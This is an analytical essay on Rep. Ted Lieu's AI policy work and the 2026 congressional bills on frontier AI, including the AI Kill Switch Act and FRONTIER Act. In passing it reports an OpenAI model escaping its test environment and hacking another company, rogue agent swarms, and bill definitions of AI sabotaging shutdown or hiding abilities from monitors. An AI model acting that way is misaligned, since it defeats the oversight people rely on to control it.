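By the time Lieu joined the task force, he had stopped insisting on an agency and was open to strengthening the existing regulators instead. The task force chose a similar approach, so he could sign its report without contradicting anything he had said since the previous summer, though the report was harder to reconcile with his January 2023 essay.

A year later, Lieu had still not committed to an approach. In an interview published in September 2024, Axios asked him whether Congress needed new laws against discrimination by AI hiring software, and he described two options. Regulators could "fit AI into that body of law" that already covers employment, or Congress could forbid a company to deploy a system until it had passed certain checks. He said it "remains to be seen" which approach the states and the federal government would take. The second resembles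 how the Food and Drug Administration treats new drugs, which was his model for an AI agency in 2023, but he did not say who would do the checking.

The interviewer also suggested that Republican leaders had discouraged almost all AI legislation. Lieu answered that "one person in GOP leadership" had made some statements and that the others' views were unclear. "Everything seems impossible until it happens," he added. He was more hopeful, at least in public, than in 2023, when he had given the prospect of defeat in Congress as a reason to ask for less than he wanted.

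He spoke with more conviction about research. He argued that private companies do little work on AI safety because it "doesn't make a lot of money". He said AI researchers were like physicists in a world where five companies owned every particle accelerator, because a handful of companies owned the computing power that advanced AI work requires. Public money might solve this problem, though an agency would not.

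It is hard to tell how much Lieu agreed with the report on its merits and how much he was settling for what 12 Republicans would sign. His record fits the second explanation slightly better. He had said from the start that Congress would have to "proceed in steps", and he has since worked on both modest bipartisan bills and a more ambitious plan for his own party.

### The American Leadership in AI Act

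Lieu and Obernolte introduced the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) on 27 April 2026, 16 months after the task force's report. It combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals, including bills that other members had already introduced separately. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, its purpose is to carry out key recommendations from the report. They fall into five groups:

- **Standards and testing:** voluntary standards, tools for evaluating AI, and a larger American role in setting international standards
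- **Research:** wider access to shared research resources, and competitions for ambitious projects
- **Government use:** updated rules on how agencies buy and manage AI, and better tracking of AI-related security flaws
- **Education and work:** training programs, and research on how AI affects jobs
- **Crime:** stronger legal remedies for victims of deepfakes, higher penalties for fraud and impersonation with AI, and support for whistleblowers

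In September 2024, the House Science Committee had approved bills on several of these subjects, covering shared computing power, flaws in AI systems and an AI center at NIST, but none became law. The first part of the new bill covers the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's new name for NIST's AI Safety Institute. Nextgov's *Lieu and Obernolte introduce consolidated AI bill package* (2026) reports that the bill would also launch several pilot programs, including one on setting standards, and offer prizes to encourage federal agencies to develop new uses of AI.

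Most of these provisions would help the government understand, buy and study AI. The strictest ones apply to people who commit crimes with it, and Lieu had included deepfakes among AI's harms in his 2023 essay. The standards for developers are voluntary, as was NIST's framework, which Lieu had criticized for that reason three years earlier. The summary from Lieu's office doesn't mention licenses or a new regulator.

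Support for whistleblowers may matter most for the dangers that Lieu described in 2023. Employees of an AI company are likely to be the first to know that a model has failed a safety test, and legal protection would make it easier for them to tell the government. But the government would also need the power to act on what they report, which an agency was meant to provide.

The bill faces a longer route than H.R. 4223 did. The U.S. Congress' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) went to seven House committees. Each considers the parts within its jurisdiction, for a period the Speaker sets. The bill's breadth can attract supporters from across the House, but it also gives more committee chairs a chance to hold it up. LegiScan's *US HB8516* (2026) lists five sponsors, of whom Obernolte is the only Republican. In September 2026 it still showed the bill as pending in the Science Committee.

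Obernolte's standing with his own leaders may not help the package pass. According to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), Scalise told reporters in June that he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chair, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation, rather than to Obernolte. Parts of the package could still pass separately. The House Science Committee drafted its own text that month for a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST, which would measure the risks of AI systems, including national security risks.

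### A commission for one party

By then Lieu was also co-chairing a different group, the House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, with Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Jeffries had announced the commission on 9 December 2025. Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone joined its leadership because they were the senior Democrats on the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, respectively.

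Jeffries said Democrats launched the commission because Republicans had "abandoned" the bipartisan task force, according to MLex's *US House Democrats launch 2026 commission on AI and the 'innovation economy'* (2025). The timing suggests another reason: Democrats needed their own AI policy to set against the president's, and a bipartisan panel could not have written one. The week of the launch, President Trump was preparing an executive order to block state regulation of AI. Pallone used the launch to criticize "blanket moratoriums" and said in the announcement from the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren that Congress should learn from what state and local governments were doing.

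The new body is not a congressional commission in the usual sense, because Congress did not create it by law and its leaders are all sitting Democrats. MeriTalk reported that every House Democrat was encouraged to take part. *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2025) lists the body's first task as helping to "craft the Democratic policy and legislative agenda on AI". The body also educates other Democrats about AI and holds briefings with people from industry, universities and civil society.

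The Democratic commission gave up the even party balance of Lieu's 2023 plan, so its members can recommend an agency, strict licensing or anything else that Democrats support without needing Republican agreement. But Republicans therefore have no reason to treat its conclusions as expert advice. Tama's finding that political credibility matters more than expertise counts against a party panel.

The commission's work in 2026 resembled a political campaign's policy research more than a formal inquiry. Jeffries held his first meeting with the group in January, a sign that Democrats were preparing for the midterm elections, according to *Jeffries to meet with new House Dem AI commission* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a news story that Lieu's office reposted. In March the Congressional Labor Caucus (2026), a group of pro-union legislators, wrote to the co-chairs about the policy framework they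 were developing. In May the three co-chairs spent two days in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Is it too close to the industry?

Critics attacked the commission on the day Jeffries announced it. *The Democrats' New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (2025), published by Sludge, a news site that investigates money in politics, described the commission as a way for Democrats to "deepen their engagement with the industry". Its most specific complaint was about Gottheimer, who held as much as tens of millions of dollars in stock in technology giants that were trying to stop states from regulating AI. The figure is imprecise because members of Congress disclose their investments in broad ranges.

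Gottheimer has said, in answer to earlier questions about his investments, that an outside manager makes the trades. That deals with the suspicion that he trades on what he learns in Congress, but he still has a conflict of interest because he gains if the companies do well and is helping to write his party's policy on them.

The commission's conduct since then supports the complaint less than its membership does. On their Bay Area trip, the co-chairs met academics, scientists, students, educators and labor experts, among others, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California’s Bay Area* (2026). This is the office's own account, and a politician facing such criticism would naturally publicize those meetings.

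Better evidence came in June, when Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft AI law that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The co-chairs rejected it the same day, which the technology giants in Sludge's story would not have wanted. In the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026), Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer wrote that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". That put them on the same side as the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union, which both opposed the plan to override state laws.

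One statement is not enough to answer the question, because rejecting a weak bill is easier than writing a strong one. The commission proposed in H.R. 4223 would not necessarily have been more independent of the industry either, since the bill let people from industry serve and did not bar members from owning shares in AI companies.

### The framework that Lieu promised

Lieu rejected the draft less than six weeks after he and Obernolte had introduced their joint package. He told Roll Call that he shared Trahan's sense of urgency, but said, "In Congress, you have to build a consensus." He also stressed that the commission spoke only for itself, not for the party's leaders or House Democrats as a whole.

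He then said that by the end of 2026 the commission would have "a framework to propose to Leader Jeffries" for the following year, when he expected Democrats to control the House. His remarks did not commit the commission to an agency. But the test he had just applied to Obernolte and Trahan would be hard to meet with voluntary standards and prize competitions alone.

If Democrats won a House majority, the framework would have a better chance than most minority-party plans. The senior Democrat on a committee usually becomes its chair when the party takes the majority, so Lofgren and Pallone, two of the commission's leaders, would normally be next in line to chair the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee. A sympathetic chair could get a bill for an AI agency past the stage where H.R. 4223 stalled, but the bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature.

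## How do the bills of 2026 turn the same fear into institutions?

By the fall of 2026, Congress had four bills that would give federal officials power over the companies building the most advanced AI, though only one would create a new agency. All four would grant this power without waiting for a study commission, and all four explicitly address disasters that H.R. 4223 never mentioned.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the oldest of these bills, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in a federal testing program before releasing their most powerful systems.

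Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June 2026. By late July they had reworked it into the U.S. House of Representatives' 74-page *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks and would allow the commerce secretary to suspend a dangerous model.

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would allow the secretary of homeland security to order a shutdown.

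Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the most sweeping bill on 23 September. The bill, summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental work. It would also pause work on other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

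| | Hawley–Blumenthal | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Sanders–Casar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Energy secretary | Commerce secretary, with a new under secretary | Homeland security secretary | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| **What triggers action** | Releasing a powerful system | An imminent risk of catastrophe | A dangerous incident that has already happened | Developing advanced AI at all |
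| **Powers on the first day** | Demand information from developers | Suspend or restrict a model | Order a shutdown or a milder step | Ban and pause begin |
| **Source of expertise** | Government testers and outside assessors | Licensed private verifiers | The department's cybersecurity agency | The new department and an expert advisory board |
| **Heaviest penalty** | Fine of at least $1 million a day | Fine of up to $10 million a day, ten years in prison | Fine of up to $20 million a day | 20 years in prison, a "corporate death penalty" for companies |
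| **Progress** | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 | Introduced in the House | Introduced in the House | Unveiled in September 2026 without a bill number |

### How much danger is enough?

H.R. 4223 left its commissioners to work out what "powerful" AI and "unacceptable" risk meant. Two of the newer bills set numerical thresholds. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

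This definition covers the AI-assisted pandemic that Lieu and Eshoo feared in 2023, as well as loss of control, which Lieu left out of his examples that year. But it excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so it would not cover a lawful military decision to let AI launch nuclear weapons, which was Lieu's standard example of AI that could destroy the world.

Lieu's own bill has a lower threshold of ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, but the harm must already have happened, and it must result from something the system did that its developer or operator did not intend. If a terrorist used a chatbot to design a virus, the secretary probably could not act until ten people had died. Even then, lawyers could argue about whether the chatbot or the terrorist had caused the deaths.

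The Kill Switch Act is much stricter about loss of control, because the secretary could act even if nobody had been hurt. It would be enough that a system sabotaged an instruction to shut it down, hid its abilities or actions from monitoring, or pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, the last condition could cover quite trivial failures, although the secretary's response would have to be proportionate.

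Incidents during "structured testing" don't count. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and hacked another AI company the week before the bill was introduced. That makes the exception awkward, because lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a system that escapes from a test is still in one. The bill's text is dated 13 July, ten days before its introduction, so Lieu may have written the exception before he knew about the incident.

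Sanders and Casar's ban would apply before anything had gone wrong. Under their summary, a system counts as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds people's cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. The word usually refers to AI well beyond that level. On 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, the ban could cover Astra, which was already on the market.

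Hawley and Blumenthal define superintelligence more narrowly. A system would also have to work autonomously for long stretches and potentially be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control. The definition matters less in their bill because the bill does not ban anything. Their testing program would cover any system that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same figure.

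A fixed number like this will go out of date, as Sam Altman warned senators in 2023. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. If a developer later built an equally dangerous model with less computing power, only Congress could bring that model under the law. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by resolution.

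The Kill Switch Act handles this better. It would initially cover systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million to rent, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, but the secretary would have to update both definitions every year. That is close to the flexibility Lieu wanted from an agency in 2023.

### What could officials do on the first day?

The Sanders–Casar bill would change the most on its first day, because its ban and pause would not depend on a working department. Developers would have to stop building advanced AI until the department had opened, written its rules and set up a process for reviewing models. After that, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would have to submit plans before starting work on a system and get approval before releasing it to the public.

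Delay would therefore hurt AI companies under the Sanders–Casar bill, because a Senate that refused to confirm the department's first secretary could prolong the pause. The industry would have a strong reason to want the department operating, but also a reason to press it to finish its rules quickly. Under H.R. 4223, a party leader who left a commission seat empty would have postponed the reports while AI companies carried on as before.

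The commerce secretary could use the FRONTIER Act's emergency power almost at once, but would first have to appoint and consult a new under secretary for AI security. The secretary could then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would lapse within 45 days unless the secretary replaced it with a final one, which would last 90 days and could be renewed if the danger remained. The company could get a hearing, and the government would have to show that it had adequate evidence. Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds.

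The rest of the FRONTIER Act would take longer. Commerce would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, and large developers would have a year to publish their plans. After that, they would have to file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee to build or operate an advanced model. This requirement resembles the registration of advanced models that Korinek suggested to Lieu in 2023.

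The emergency power in Lieu's bill would also be available immediately, but the duty to keep a working off switch would begin only after the Department of Homeland Security wrote a rule, which it would have 90 days to do. That duty may be the more important part of the bill, because a shutdown order binds the company, and the company can't carry it out if the system resists and there is no working off switch.

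A company would have fewer protections under the Kill Switch Act than under the FRONTIER Act. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and if the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the order would have no expiry date. This speed makes sense when a system is out of control, but it is harder to defend if an order stays in force for months after the danger has passed.

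Neither emergency power could do much about an openly released model once people had downloaded it, a problem that Lieu raised about Meta's Llama 2 in 2023. When the secretary updates the definitions, the Kill Switch Act requires considering how a developer makes a model available. That could bring more developers who release models openly under the law, but it would not recall the copies people already have.

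The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the energy secretary 90 days to start testing. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and the model itself if the secretary needed them for the program. But the bill would bar release only by developers who do not cooperate, so it would not let the secretary stop a company from releasing a model that did badly in the tests.

### Who would know enough to decide?

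In 2023, Lieu argued for an agency partly because it would have expert staff. His 2026 bill would rely on the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA's director would exercise most of the homeland security secretary's powers under the bill. CISA knows about hacking, which is what OpenAI's model had done, but it would also have to judge whether a model had concealed its abilities or pursued a goal of its own, and few people know how to do that. The bill provides for consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but does not create a body of AI experts.

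The agency might also learn about incidents late. The Kill Switch Act would give companies 15 days to report one, which is a long delay when the agency may need to use an emergency power. The FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours, or 24 hours to tell law enforcement about an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The FRONTIER Act would rely on private companies for much of its expertise. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would assess the developer's safety measures at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

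The developer would choose and hire its own verifier, so a lenient verifier might win more business. The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry. It also directs the under secretary to revoke a verifier's license if the models it approves turn out to be unsafe, unless the developer ignored the verifier's warning. But victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for willful misconduct, which removes one reason for verifiers to be careful.

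The verifiers would also find it very hard to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. The FRONTIER Act counts them as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Engineers and doctors can estimate those probabilities for a bridge or a drug from past cases, but nobody has comparable records for a model that evades human control. There may also be too few qualified verifiers, and developers would not have to hire one until a year after Commerce had licensed the first verifier able to take on work.

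Hawley and Blumenthal would rely on the government's own tests, with some outside assessors and with testers who simulate attacks as skillfully as a sophisticated enemy. The energy secretary would have 360 days from the bill's passage to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include "a new office within an existing agency, a new agency, or additional funding". H.R. 4223 would have given its commission the same task on much the same timetable.

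The energy secretary would have much better evidence than Lieu's commissioners, who could not have compelled companies to provide anything. But the secretary is a member of the president's cabinet, while the commission would have had ten seats for each party, and Congress might discount the secretary's plan as the president's opinion.

In 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed an oversight body that would license AI companies. Under their new bill, the energy secretary would recommend licensing requirements, and the rest would wait for a later vote. Lieu softened his own proposal in much the same way in 2023, but Hawley and Blumenthal would have officials test AI systems in the meantime.

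Sanders and Casar's Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit most of its staff from scratch, competing with AI companies. Blumenthal had warned in 2023 about creating agencies without enough expertise. The department would also have a harder job than the others, because it would monitor advanced systems from development onward, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and, if anyone built a superintelligence, supervise its destruction.

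### Who should hold the switch?

Trahan told a conference in September that her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", instead of "buried inside the national security apparatus", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The FRONTIER Act partly supports her claim, since it would require the commerce secretary to publish final emergency orders, with redactions, while the Hawley–Blumenthal tests would be classified. But the Commerce Department also promotes American business, so its secretary could be reluctant to suspend a leading company's best product.

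Even without these bills, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to temporarily cut off access to new models from Anthropic, Roll Call reported. This weakens the claim that the government has no power over a dangerous model, but it strengthens the case for a clear procedure. Lieu wanted the government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to a news story in *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Hawley made a similar argument for his bill, saying that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted "to put a little more process around it".

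The FRONTIER Act goes further. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict an advanced model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own procedure, unless another law expressly referred to that part of the act. The rule would protect companies from improvised orders, but it could also leave much of the Kill Switch Act without effect if Congress passed both bills, because Lieu's text contains no such reference.

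Both emergency powers are optional, and they would belong to cabinet secretaries whom the president can fire. President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" in September and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A secretary who worked for him might never issue an order. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general sue developers who break its disclosure and auditing rules, but they could not order a shutdown.

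### The fight over state laws

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, caused most of the trouble for Obernolte and Trahan. Their June draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would have affected safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk or pay up to $1 million a day.

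Lieu and the other co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission rejected the draft the day it came out. They wrote that many of the groups they had consulted agreed it could not be "the basis for productive dialogue". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued that states had acted while Congress stalled, and that the draft would turn the states' minimum standard into a maximum.

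Brendan Steinhauser, who runs another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, was more sympathetic. He praised the draft for addressing catastrophic risk and loss of control, and for having sponsors from both parties. But he thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that this one did not.

Trahan's office replied that the state safety laws would be "federalized". It argued that their rules on disclosure, audits and whistleblowers belonged at the federal level, and that state attorneys general could still enforce them. This fairly answers the worry that nobody would enforce the rules, but it does not answer Carson's objection, because states could not pass a stricter standard if a new danger appeared and Congress did nothing.

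The July text of the FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban to state laws that impose new obligations on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. But the text sets no end date for the ban, although Roll Call was still describing a three-year limit in September. This may be worse for safety groups than a broader but temporary ban, because it permanently blocks the kinds of state law that deal with catastrophe.

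In September, some Democrats and safety advocates were still withholding support from the bill because of its preemption clause. Hakeem Jeffries, whose commission had rejected Trahan's draft three months earlier, nevertheless cited her work as an example of what his party was doing on AI.

### Is a ban too much?

The Sanders–Casar bill has supporters inside the AI companies. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report (Cappelletti, 2026), quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. These endorsements show that some people who know the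 technology well take the danger seriously, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

Sanders argued that if the companies' leaders admitted they were losing control, it was irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. He compared the possible harm to the Chernobyl disaster or a global pandemic. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes the aim as stopping "machines humans cannot control". The sponsors of H.R. 4223 did not express this fear in 2023.

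Steinhauser gave Sanders and Casar credit for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban. He wanted "a more measured approach" and, in an earlier essay, an enforceable agreement between the United States and China. Other critics, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed any moratorium for the same reason, saying America would lose its lead over China.

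Casar answered that relying on voluntary commitments, based on each company's own tolerance for risk, "is not how this works in any other industry". He also pointed out that the pause would not apply to all AI and said he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

None of this fully answers the objection about China, because the American pause would start before any agreement existed. Whether that is acceptable depends on how controllable one thinks superintelligence would be. Sanders and Casar assume it would escape everyone's control. If so, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and an American pause at least removes the leading developers from the race. Johnson assumes its owners could control it, in which case a one-sided pause could give a rival an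 enormous advantage.

### From a study commission to an emergency power

Lieu's kill switch is consistent with his earlier approach to AI. He once wanted 20 experts to spend a year on recommendations before Congress regulated AI, but he did not apply that approach to every danger. His 2023 bill on nuclear launch did not wait for experts, and the kill switch is a similar exception, since people who disagree about how to regulate hiring software can still agree that a company should be able to turn off its own AI system.

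In 2023 Lieu treated AI as a tool that people might misuse or build badly. His 2026 bill instead defines a "loss-of-control scenario" and lists ways it might happen, such as a system gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The OpenAI incident helps explain why loss of control seemed a more real danger. The company disclosed the incident only days before Lieu introduced the bill, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), though the date on the bill's text suggests that he was already working on it.

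Politics probably mattered too. Moran, the Republican cosponsor, said the issue needed "achievable policy", according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. A short bill about one power is easier to explain and support than a plan for regulating all of AI. Moran also said that AI would keep advancing "and it should", according to the news story that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted. Republicans can accept that position more easily than a pause in AI development.

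Lieu also still wants a group to work out a broader policy. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, an Axios story (Solender, 2026), reported that Lieu had privately asked Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won the House. The emergency power therefore looks like protection while Congress debates the rest, much as the nuclear launch bill was.

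The Kill Switch Act would also make the Homeland Security Department more of a regulator than the bill's title suggests. The department would write binding rules every year, issue subpoenas, inspect companies and fine them. The commission in H.R. 4223 could only have recommended such powers. Lieu would give them to an existing agency, but only for a small part of AI.

### The obstacle that Lieu named in 2023

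Lieu doubted in January 2023 that Congress would create an AI agency in one step. The Sanders–Casar bill faces the same obstacle, and it proposes a whole department and a ban. Cappelletti gave it "long odds" in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

The other three bills add duties to existing departments, so they avoid the obstacle as Lieu worded it. The FRONTIER Act also licenses the verifiers rather than the AI companies, which avoids part of the Republican leaders' 2024 objection to licensing. These are sensible responses to a complaint about bureaucracy, and a legislator who dislikes new agencies could vote for any of the three.

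By September 2026, however, the leaders were objecting to much more than new agencies. Johnson said AI companies could "self-police" and did not need the government to tell them to slow down. Trump rejected any guardrail except himself. Such objections apply as much to a shutdown order from Homeland Security as to a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The Senate was less hostile but no closer to a vote. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on a separate AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, but was not sure it would win support. His deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote on any AI legislation in the short time available. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that held the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, wanted independent testing and strong federal standards, and opposed preemption if those standards were too weak. So a bill light enough for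 Republican leaders might have lost some of the Democrats it needed to reach 60 votes.

Unlike Lieu in 2023, the sponsors had a run of alarming events to support their case. In their letter asking for a vote, Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had also just publicly warned of existential risk. Solender noted that the two parties cooperate most often in crises, as they did after the pandemic and the January 6 attack on the Capitol. But Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day.

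According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (26 November 2026), Lieu had become chair of the House Democratic Caucus and still wanted Congress to pass the shutdown powers in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of a new Congress. He would need Johnson to allow a vote, 60 senators to let the bill through and Trump to sign it, all by 3 January 2027.
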